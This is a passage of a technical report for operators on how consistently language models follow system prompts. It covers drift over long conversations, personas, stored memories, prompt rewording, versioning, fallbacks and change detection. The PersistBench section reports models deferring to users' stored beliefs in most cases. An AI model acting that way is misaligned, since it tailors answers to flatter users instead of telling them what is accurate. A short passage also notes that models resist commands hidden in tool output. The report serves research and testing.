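| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 38.6% |

The robustness scores look worse than the models' typical behaviour because every conversation ends with three failures, so a ten-turn conversation can score at most 70%. Conversations ended most often around turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12. Jia and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how much complexity the models can track. But the early peak may partly reflect the three-failure rule, since no conversation can end before the third turn.

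Compliance varied widely with the kind of rule. On average, the ten models obeyed bans on particular words 89% of the time but used a keyword the exact number of times requested only 36% of the time.

The tested rules came from the user, while the system prompt gave a general outline of the task. Jia and colleagues removed the system prompt in a smaller test of 50 conversations. Gemini 3 Pro's robustness fell from 61.5% to 52.2%, and its conversations ended almost five turns earlier. DeepSeek-V3.2's robustness fell by 3 points and Llama 4's rose by 2, but these changes are small enough that they could be chance. A general system prompt can help a strong model throughout a long conversation, even when the specific rules come from the user.

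In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations and compared their accuracy on the first and last turns. The rules again came from the user, and a reply counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force.

| Rules from the user | Average fall in accuracy | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the start | 26% | 12% or less |
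| Three, at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

Some of the 63% fall came from having more rules to follow rather than from forgetting, since the last reply had to satisfy three rules and the first only one. But accuracy also fell lower than in conversations that had three rules from the start, so adding rules gradually did make them harder to follow.

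A system prompt might hold up better than these user rules did, because an operator's software would keep sending it. When a conversation outgrew a model's input limit, Canaverde and colleagues kept only the most recent part, so the original rule may have been lost. But this cutting can't explain the whole decline. In the conversations with random changes, every active rule was at most 15 turns old, and accuracy still fell by 27%.

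### Personas

Operators often give a model a character as well as rules, and characters drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 after 28 turns.

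In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models playing a character also moved back towards how they behaved without one. A character very different from a model's usual manner may therefore be harder to maintain than a polite, helpful shop assistant.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer service, and that reminders of the goal made it settle at a lower level. The ADHD persona, however, was still fading at turn 28. Leins and colleagues suggest that a customer's requests may keep bringing a model back to its task, whereas the friend in their conversations did not restate the student's character.

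A model's default manner can also shift over a long conversation. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) interrupted copies of 57 long sessions, mostly programming work, with unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model that would normally say it had no preferences might answer "Python". For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

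In a test of 23 models on one session, 17 shifted by at least 0.3 points on a 3-point scale. Across all the sessions, the shift was present by the first checkpoint and did not grow afterward. Among models added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. The sizes of these shifts are uncertain because they depend on which model does the scoring. When five model families scored the wider set of sessions, their scores differed even on the average direction of the change, though they agreed on which models shifted more.

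### Different users under one prompt

The subject of a conversation can affect how well a model stays in character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three open models and found that they drifted most from their usual assistant character in conversations about philosophy and therapy. By the same measure, they stayed stable in coding conversations. A help desk model may therefore be steadier when customers ask about orders than when they talk about a divorce.

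Some models' performance also varies with the user's writing style. Jia and colleagues divided EvolIF's simulated users into formal and informal writers. GPT-5 performed about equally well with both. Gemini 3 Pro and four other models did better with formal users, and the remaining four did better with informal ones. The two groups also had different conversations, so style may not explain the whole gap.

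These tests did not compare the same request across dialects or languages, but an operator can. The kitchen shop could write 500 return requests in standard English and have fluent speakers translate each into another dialect or language without changing the facts. It should also send each original twice, because some decisions would change even when the wording didn't. If the identical pairs disagree in 20 cases and the translated pairs in 50, the language is probably having an effect. The shop should then check whether most of the changes turn approvals into refusals. If they do, speakers of that language are getting worse service as well as less predictable decisions.

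### Stored memories

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can save facts about a user and add them to later conversations. The model may then receive different input for two users even if the operator wrote only one system prompt. In a product built on an API, this happens only if the operator's software stores the facts and sends them to the model.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) put an average of ten stored memories per case into the system prompts of 18 models. In 200 cases, the memories had nothing to do with the question. In another 200, they recorded the user's beliefs, identity or claimed expertise, which should not have changed the answer. A further 100 cases required the model to use a memory.

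| Model | Irrelevant memory affected the answer | Answer deferred to the user | Useful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The figures in the first two columns overstate how often users would meet these problems, because the researchers searched for cases that made other models fail. They also counted a case as a failure if any of its three replies was bad, so irrelevant memories affected between 18% and 53% of the median model's individual replies. The memories do seem to cause these failures, which became 2 to 12 times rarer when the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases.

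This deference means that a user's identity and opinions can change an answer even when the instructions are otherwise identical. Models deferred in 96% of the cases about identity, 93% of those about professional beliefs and 89% of those about health. A customer whose stored profile says "believes shops always owe a full refund" might get a more generous reading of the returns policy than the next customer.

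Telling models to ignore memories by default reduced both problems but made the models miss useful facts more often. An automatically optimised prompt struck a better balance. It told the model to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's opinions as fact.

Filtering the memories before they reached the model had the same trade-off. With a strict similarity filter, irrelevant memories stopped affecting answers and deference fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Pulipaka and colleagues advise operators not to store unsuitable memories. For example, the kitchen shop has good reason to save a customer's past orders but little reason to save their opinions about refunds.

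### Repeating the instructions

Repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt places it close to the model's next reply. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes earlier research in which this often restored compliance to 90–100%. Li and colleagues also found that repeating the system prompt helped, especially late in a conversation, but the repetition took up much of the space available for input.

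Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder for the ADHD persona, including reminders on a fixed schedule and reminders that the software sent only when it detected drift.

| Reminder | Final score (initial score 26 to 28) | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Two general sentences | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22% to 27% |
| The whole persona again | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35% to 38% |
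| Correction of specific behaviour | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending reminders only after signs of drift had no overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. The effect of each reminder also wore off quickly, possibly because the software deleted the reminder after the next reply. With scheduled reminders, scores stayed roughly level over intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points over intervals without one.

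The specific corrections worked best, but they needed four models to rate the conversation every four turns and a model to write the correction. The corrections also addressed the same 18 behaviours that made up the final score, which may have exaggerated their advantage. An operator could use a simpler version for rules that software can check. If the help desk mentions a delivery date, the software could insert a reminder before the next reply saying that the shop doesn't promise dates.

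### System messages during a conversation

An operator can put a reminder in the user's message, but the model may then give it only the user's authority. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes how to give a reminder the operator's authority. The operator's software adds a system message after the user's latest message, and this system message takes priority over the user and any conflicting earlier system text. Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's newest models accept these messages, but Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 returns an error.

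Adding a message also takes less computation than editing the original system prompt, because the server can reuse its cached calculations for the earlier text.

Reminders can pile up, though. If the kitchen shop repeated its 600-token prompt with every customer message, the twentieth request would contain 20 copies, or 12,000 tokens. Anthropic is testing an option that removes a system message from the model's input once the next user message arrives. With that option, the twentieth request would contain only the original prompt and one reminder, or 1,200 tokens.

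The wording and position of these messages still matter. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, so the company recommends stating what has changed instead of telling the model to ignore the user. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may disregard a system message placed straight after a tool's output because they are trained to resist commands hidden there. Operators should keep web pages and other outside text out of system messages, since Claude would treat that text as the operator's instructions.

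Anthropic gives no compliance rates for these messages. Leins and colleagues sent their reminders as user messages labelled "System:". They didn't test genuine system messages, which might work better on Claude.

### Starting a fresh session

Starting a new session clears the earlier conversation, including any bad replies that the model might imitate. In work by Laban and colleagues, models that stopped following the word limit over several turns mostly followed it when they received all the parts of the task together. This suggests that the software should begin the new session by sending all the facts that still matter in one message.

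Summarising a conversation and continuing from the summary does not reliably reduce drift. Ding and colleagues examined 169 points at which coding software had compressed a session, and on average the drift hardly changed. A scripted exchange of about 78 tokens, which told the model that it was an AI assistant and showed it the required format, restored the usual style in nearly all the models they tested. Unrelated text with the same structure fixed format errors just as well, so the interruption may matter as much as the reminder.

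Restarting also discards useful information. In the coding sessions, models filled in their next tool call more accurately when they had the history of the same task, including its file names and error messages. A new session also doesn't clear stored memories, which the software will add again unless the user or operator deletes them. The kitchen shop could start a new session when a customer finishes a return and asks about a new order, but it should keep the old one while the return is in dispute.

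## How much does rewording an instruction change the result?

In recent models, rewording an instruction usually changes the average test score by a few percentage points or less, but it can still change the answers to many individual questions. Unlike the variation between identical requests, this effect comes from a change in the input. Even a difference in spacing, synonyms or politeness that a person would disregard gives the model a different sequence of tokens, which leads to different logits.

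### Why fixed settings can't remove it

Suppose that under the shop's rule about "unused" goods, the model has a 55% chance of approving the return of the kettle from the earlier example, which was opened but never boiled water. The shop then changes the rule to "goods that have not been used", and the chance falls to 45%. At temperature 1, the help desk would approve somewhat fewer of these returns. At temperature zero, it would approve all of them under the first wording and decline all of them under the second, because greedy decoding picks the most likely answer. A fixed seed or a batch-invariant server would make each result repeatable, but wouldn't make the two wordings produce the same result.

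Nicholson also tested small wording changes at temperature zero. Replacing words with synonyms raised the fraction of distinct texts from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures count any difference in the text, so they don't show how often the meaning changed.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) compared rewording a prompt with repeating it unchanged. They tested five models that grade other models' text, using five equivalent versions of each grading prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

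| Who graded | Instructions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature near zero | Identical | 0.89 |
| Models, temperature near zero | Reworded | 0.40 |
| Models, temperature 0.7 | Identical | 0.39 |
| People | Reworded | 0.80 |

The 0.40 is an average over eight kinds of judgement, and the paper also gives a lower overall figure of 0.24. By either figure, rewording changed the models' judgements far more than people's. But at a temperature of 0.7, randomness alone caused about as much disagreement as rewording did at a temperature near zero. Operators who run a model at its default temperature may therefore struggle to see the effect of an edit unless they repeat each request.

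### How researchers measure it

In a typical experiment, researchers write several equivalent prompts and run the same test with each, keeping the questions and correct answers fixed. The spread is the best score minus the worst. If four wordings score 79%, 81%, 83% and 84%, the spread is 5 points. As with text agreement, results from different numbers of wordings aren't comparable, because an extra wording can widen the spread but not narrow it.

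In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts. Their grammar generated equivalent layouts by varying capital letters, spacing, numbering style and the separator after a label such as "Passage". Over 53 tasks with ten random layouts each, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the spread reached 76 for LLaMA-2-13B. In a larger search, GPT-3.5, a hosted model, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

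In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using paraphrased instructions that GPT-3.5 wrote and they checked by hand. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one version of Flan-T5 by 28% on average and raised that of a larger version by 46%. On one task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one paraphrase and ninth with another. A review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a similar case from 2024, in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best.

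Paraphrasing affects later models much less, but errors in the text still reduce their accuracy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests. The table shows the average number of points each model lost with the most harmful change of each type.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
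|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing lowered the scores of six of the eight models in the main test by less than 1 point. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made some questions easier by putting them into more standard English. The losses also include some ordinary variation, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and the table reports the worst result of each type. Opus 4.5 was more accurate when asked to reason step by step, but three kinds of word-level change still lowered its score by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning.

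### Ten versions of the same instruction

A model can score well on average and still follow a rule in one wording but break it in another. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFEval++, a benchmark built to find such cases. It starts with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose rules software can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. A language model wrote nine close variants of each prompt, three of each type in the table. The original prompt in this example asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

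| Type of variant | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Only the wording | A blog-style article on the same subject, still at least 400 words |
| Distractor | An extra, compatible rule that doesn't affect the score | The same post, with a blank line between paragraphs |
| Reconfiguration | The details of the rule or the task | The same post, but around 450 words |

Automatic rewriting can produce faulty prompts, so a second model checked every variant. Its instructions included the scoring code, so it could catch prompts that didn't match what the code tested. In a trial, it caught 898 of 900 deliberately damaged prompts. Dong and colleagues also repaired some of the original prompts, including one that told the model both to repeat a sentence containing commas and to avoid commas.

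The main measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 groups in which the model passes the original prompt and all nine variants. It resembles pass^k, except that each try uses a different prompt instead of repeating the same one. The next table also gives results for smaller sets of four prompts, each made up of the original and the three variants of one type.

| Model | Original only | With 3 rephrasings | With 3 distractors | With 3 reconfigurations | All ten |
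|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 did best of the 46 models, but its score still fell by 17.5 points, or 18.3%. Qwen3-0.6B fell the most, losing 61.8% of its original score. Rephrasing alone accounts for a smaller part of these drops. GPT-5 lost 5.5 points when it had to pass three rephrasings as well as the original, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 3.2 points.

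Reliable@10 can fall even when the average reply is no worse, because it requires a model to pass all ten prompts in a group. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual reliable@10 is higher, so its failures must cluster in certain groups of prompts.

Some of the fall could also come from randomness, at least for GPT-5, which doesn't accept a temperature of zero. Dong and colleagues checked this with four open models by running each original prompt ten times at temperature 1. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten runs on 85.6% of the prompts, compared with 71.0% for the ten different prompts under greedy decoding. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.0% and 58.8%. Changing the prompt therefore lowered scores more than random sampling did, but the comparison covers all three types of variant, and some set a slightly harder task.

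Reliability depended heavily on the rule. When models had to pass every version of a prompt, the average score across six leading models fell from 99% to 96% for putting a title in a required format, and from 80% to 39% for writing entirely in capital letters. For rules about word counts, the drop varied by model. GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, and Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%.

### Personas and pep talks

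Dong and colleagues also changed the system prompt while leaving the task and its rules in the user's message. They compared each model's default with three personas, a Python programmer and a prompt that urged the model to follow instructions. Some personas lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, even though they didn't conflict with the rules. The prompt about following instructions didn't improve results. The same persona could lower one model's score but not another's, as happened with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

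A shop that gives its help desk a cheerful personality should therefore test its formatting rules again, and it shouldn't expect a line such as "follow all instructions carefully" to fix any that the model stops following. For rules that software can test, checking the reply and trying again works better. When software picked out any reply that passed from three attempts at each prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B was more reliable than Llama 3.3 70B with one attempt.

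### Is the model inconsistent, or the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose the right answer is "B" and, after a rewording, the model writes "the second option". Software that looks for the letter marks this wrong, although the answer hasn't changed. Other tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, without letting it write a reply. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many tasks.

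Hua and colleagues tested whether rigid scoring exaggerates the effect of rewording by running seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the small model Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template when software compared probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether the written answers meant the same as the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. On a mathematics benchmark, where the ordinary scoring software could recognise equivalent expressions, scores varied little under both methods. This is good evidence that rigid scoring produced many of the largest spreads.

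But as with repeated requests, individual answers can change even when the average stays steady. Human raters checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The table shows how often a model was right under every template or wrong under every one.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
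| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH (competition problems) | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues read the combined figure of 73% as a sign that wording hardly matters. That is reasonable for someone comparing models by their average scores, but less so for a customer with one question. On more than a quarter of the questions, a different template could have turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. Some of GPT-4.1 mini's answers might also have changed if the researchers had repeated the same prompt.

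Single runs of two phrasings often differ by chance alone. If a model answers a question correctly about 60% of the time, even a gap of nearly 14 points between 100 runs of each phrasing could be due to chance. The Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report* (2025) therefore tested each question many times under each phrasing, and found that politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others.

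When a model is used to judge meaning, the wording of its own prompt can also affect the result. Subasic and colleagues found that judges were most consistent when checking an answer against supplied evidence (0.69), less so when comparing it with a correct answer (0.47), and least when rating open-ended replies (0.28). Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on the science questions with a second judge model, and their human raters largely agreed with the first, so a faulty judge probably doesn't explain their finding. Results are less reliable when a study rates helpfulness or style with a single judge prompt.

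Average behaviour also stayed stable in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which asked models whether to attend first to a living subject or an object. Another model labelled their free-form answers. The paper used 262 rewritten questions, after two other models had screened out rewrites that changed the meaning. It found no statistically reliable shift in how often the four models tested put the living subject first, though opposite changes on individual questions could have cancelled out.

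The scoring objection is weak against IFEval++, because its rules are about the form of the reply. A 390-word post breaks a 400-word minimum however good it is, and a program that needs a particular format will fail without it. The objection is fairer for the *Brittlebench* results, because models were asked for the letter of the answer and a correct reply in another form could have been marked wrong.

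### Editing one line of a working prompt

An edit to the system prompt affects every conversation, not just one as a customer's choice of words does. The size of the edit poorly predicts its effect. Subasic and colleagues found almost no correlation between how similar two prompts were in meaning and how closely the judges' verdicts agreed.

The kitchen shop can test an edit on saved customer messages, spelling mistakes included, for which it has already decided the right outcome. As in the test of dialects, it should also rerun the old prompt to see how many decisions change without an edit. Suppose that across 300 messages, the rerun changes 9 decisions and the new prompt changes 27. If 14 of those 27 went from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong, accuracy has barely changed, but the shop should still read the 13 new errors before deciding whether to keep the edit.

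Rewording an instruction changes the result most when the decision is close. In the example of the unused kettle, the new wording lowered the chance of approval from 55% to 45%. The same change in the logits would have lowered a 5% chance only to about 3.4%. A rule that an opened box counts as used would therefore protect the shop better than searching for the ideal synonym. The order of the rules can also matter. Dong and colleagues describe earlier research in which models often followed several rules better when the hardest came first.

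An operator who tries many wordings and keeps the best may overestimate its accuracy. If ten wordings each give the right answer 90% of the time, and the operator tests each on a different 100 messages, the best will score about 94% on average by luck. The operator should test the winner again on new messages. For tasks with countable answers, such as sorting complaints, the operator could instead use several wordings and combine the results. Subasic and colleagues found that a selective version of this method gave 86% of the benefit of using five wordings every time, at about twice the cost of a single request instead of five times.

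A wording chosen this way may not suit another model. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's performance on one model correlated only weakly with its performance on another, so the saved messages are worth rerunning whenever the shop changes models.

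## Does the same configuration behave the same over time and across providers?

An operator can keep the same model name, system prompt and settings for months and still see its product's behaviour change. A fixed model name keeps the weights the same, but the provider can change the software around the model and eventually retires the model. Companies that host the same open model can also serve it differently.

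### What a model name pins

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights and configuration behind a model ID never change, and an updated model gets a new ID. This guarantee doesn't cover the serving infrastructure, which includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. Anthropic says that if a model starts to behave differently under the same ID, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

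A model name without a date can be either a snapshot or an alias, which the provider can point at a different version. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model IDs with the Claude 4.6 generation, so `claude-opus-5` is a snapshot. For earlier models, the undated name is an alias for the latest dated snapshot.

OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias points to the latest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, about six to nine weeks apart. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* lists no dated version, so an operator who dislikes an update can't return to the previous version under that name. OpenAI recommends its other models for products in regular use.

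| Name | What it refers to | Can the model behind it change? |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-opus-5` | A snapshot | No |
| `claude-opus-4-5` | The latest dated snapshot of Opus 4.5 | Yes, if Anthropic adds a snapshot |
| `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` | A snapshot | No |
| `gpt-6-astra` | The only name listed for GPT-6 Astra | Unclear |
| `chat-latest` | The latest model in ChatGPT | Yes, regularly |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes `gpt-6-astra` in a combined list of "snapshots and aliases" without specifying which it is.

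Behavior can also depend on the version of the provider's interface. Anthropic's interface version of October 21, 2026 rejects temperature on every model, including older ones that still accept it through earlier versions. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI changed how its Responses API handles `instructions`, the system prompt field. Operators should therefore record the interface version and the full request along with the model name.

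### Retirement dates

Even a snapshot lasts only until the provider shuts it down. The table compares the date in each model's name with its shutdown date on the Anthropic or OpenAI API.

| Model | Date in the name | Shutdown | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
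| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised ones, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. However, OpenAI's table lists the notice date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as October 14, 2026, only three months before they shut down.

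Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so the operator will notice. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google Cloud's two Claude services set their own retirement dates, and the same model may last longer there. Retirement also ends research that requires access to the model. Much of the evidence on repeated requests comes from GPT-4o, and from January 2027 researchers won't be able to repeat those tests through OpenAI's standard API. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback, has committed to preserving its models' weights, and hopes to make past models available again.

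The same system prompt can have a different effect after a model is replaced. For example, operators often told earlier Claude models to check their own work. Claude Opus 5 does this unprompted, and Anthropic advises removing the instruction because it now causes too much checking. Opus 5 also hands work to other agents more readily than earlier models did, so an agent product may need a new instruction to limit this.

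The recommended replacement for GPT-4o is GPT-6 Luna, a reasoning model that accepts a temperature setting only with reasoning off. If the kitchen shop's help desk uses GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.2, it will have to change its settings as well as the model name. OpenAI suggests running representative requests on both models before switching.

### When another model answers

An operator can also request one model and get a reply from another. Several recent Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API then returns a refusal by default, but an operator can have it retry the request on a fallback model. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted fallbacks for Opus 5.5.

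If the kitchen shop turns this option on and a classifier wrongly flags a customer's question about descaling chemicals, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Opus 5.5. If the customer then asks about returning a kettle, Opus 4.8 may answer that too, because the API keeps sending the conversation to the fallback for about an hour. Another customer who asks only about returning a kettle gets an answer from Opus 5.5. Customers may therefore get answers about returns from different models, even though the shop's code contains one system prompt and one model name.

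A single reply can come from two models. If the classifier stops a reply while it is streaming to the customer, the fallback model continues from the partial text. If the software is waiting for the complete reply, the API discards the partial text and the fallback model writes the reply from the beginning.

The same flagged question can also produce an answer at one time of day and a refusal at another, because the operator gets the refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit.

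Each response names the model that produced it, and the operator should store that name with the reply. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software stores it automatically, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. An operator can choose the fallback models or use Anthropic's default, which depends on the type of refusal. Anthropic may change its recommendations.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Claude's apps switch models automatically, whereas API customers must opt in, so people who use the apps have less control.

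### Early evidence of drift

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changes over time, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%.

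Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected to the scoring. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime". The June version also put Markdown formatting marks around its code, and the original researchers had tried to run the replies without removing them, so the code itself may have been as good as before.

Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime to the test. GPT-4's accuracy then fell from 84% to 51%, a much smaller drop, but the June version was still close to guessing. The formatting change was also a problem for any product that ran the model's replies directly as code, though it wasn't evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

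Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared two openly different versions. It therefore shows what can happen when an operator accepts an update, but not that a provider changed a model without changing its name.

### Detecting a change from one token

Chauvin and colleagues (December 2025) check for unannounced changes by sending a model the letter "x" and requesting one token in reply. The interface also returns the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A change to the weights usually affects nearly every reply, so even this meaningless prompt can reveal it.

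The log-probabilities fluctuate between identical requests because of server load, so one different value proves nothing. The method therefore collects several responses from each of two periods and averages each token's log-probability within each period. The size of the change is

S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are token i's averages in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.6 in the second. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so S is 0.3.

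To test whether ordinary fluctuation could explain that figure, the software mixes the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. It repeats this many times. If only 1% of the random splits give a value of 0.3 or more, the model or the software running it has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five small open models and 290 copies altered by extra training, random noise in the weights, or the removal of some weights. The table compares the method with two others. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

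| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The method could detect a single step of ordinary extra training. All three methods were worse at detecting LoRA, a type of training that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

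### What the monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one company) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 42% chance of going a year without one.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open models, which customers might expect to be stable because their weights are published. The study found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. By the rule of three used earlier for failure rates, this is still compatible with up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. One change affected GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service.

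These changes remain suspected because no provider confirmed one. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of only a superficial change in the tokenizer.

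To avoid false alarms, the researchers reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and far outside the endpoint's normal range, so they may have missed smaller changes. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The example above, with an S of 0.3, would not have met this threshold.

### When providers withhold log-probabilities

The method works only if the provider returns log-probabilities. In the same study, 164 of 710 reachable endpoints on OpenRouter (23%) returned them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them. A provider can also obstruct the check by rejecting requests for very short replies. In September 2025, requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to require a token limit of at least 16, though requests through OpenAI's own interface did not.

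Without log-probabilities, an operator has to compare replies, which takes far more requests. Suppose a shop's help desk approves the return of an opened kettle in 60% of runs, and an update lowers this to 50%. The shop would need about 390 runs before the update and 390 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. With log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues compared only 24 one-token responses from each period.

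One advantage of comparing replies is that it can measure the behaviour the operator cares about. A change in the log-probabilities after "x" doesn't show whether the help desk still follows its returns policy. Checking the first token can also miss a change that only shortens replies.

### Faults under an unchanged name

In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Claude's replies while the model names stayed the same (InfoQ, 2025, summarising Anthropic's postmortem).

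| Fault | Models affected | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in routing requests by context window | Sonnet 4 | 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| Wrongly configured servers that corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 for Opus, and to September 2 for Sonnet |
| A compiler bug in the step that finds the likeliest tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

The faults were hard to find because they overlapped and had different symptoms on different types of hardware. Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so two customers who sent the same request in the same hour could have gotten very different results. Anthropic found the causes by September 12 and closed the incident on September 17, according to its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

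Some users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a worse model at busy times. Willison quotes the company's denial that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring compared one 24-hour period with the next, so it would not have detected a provider that switched to a cheaper model every evening, since both periods would have included the switch.

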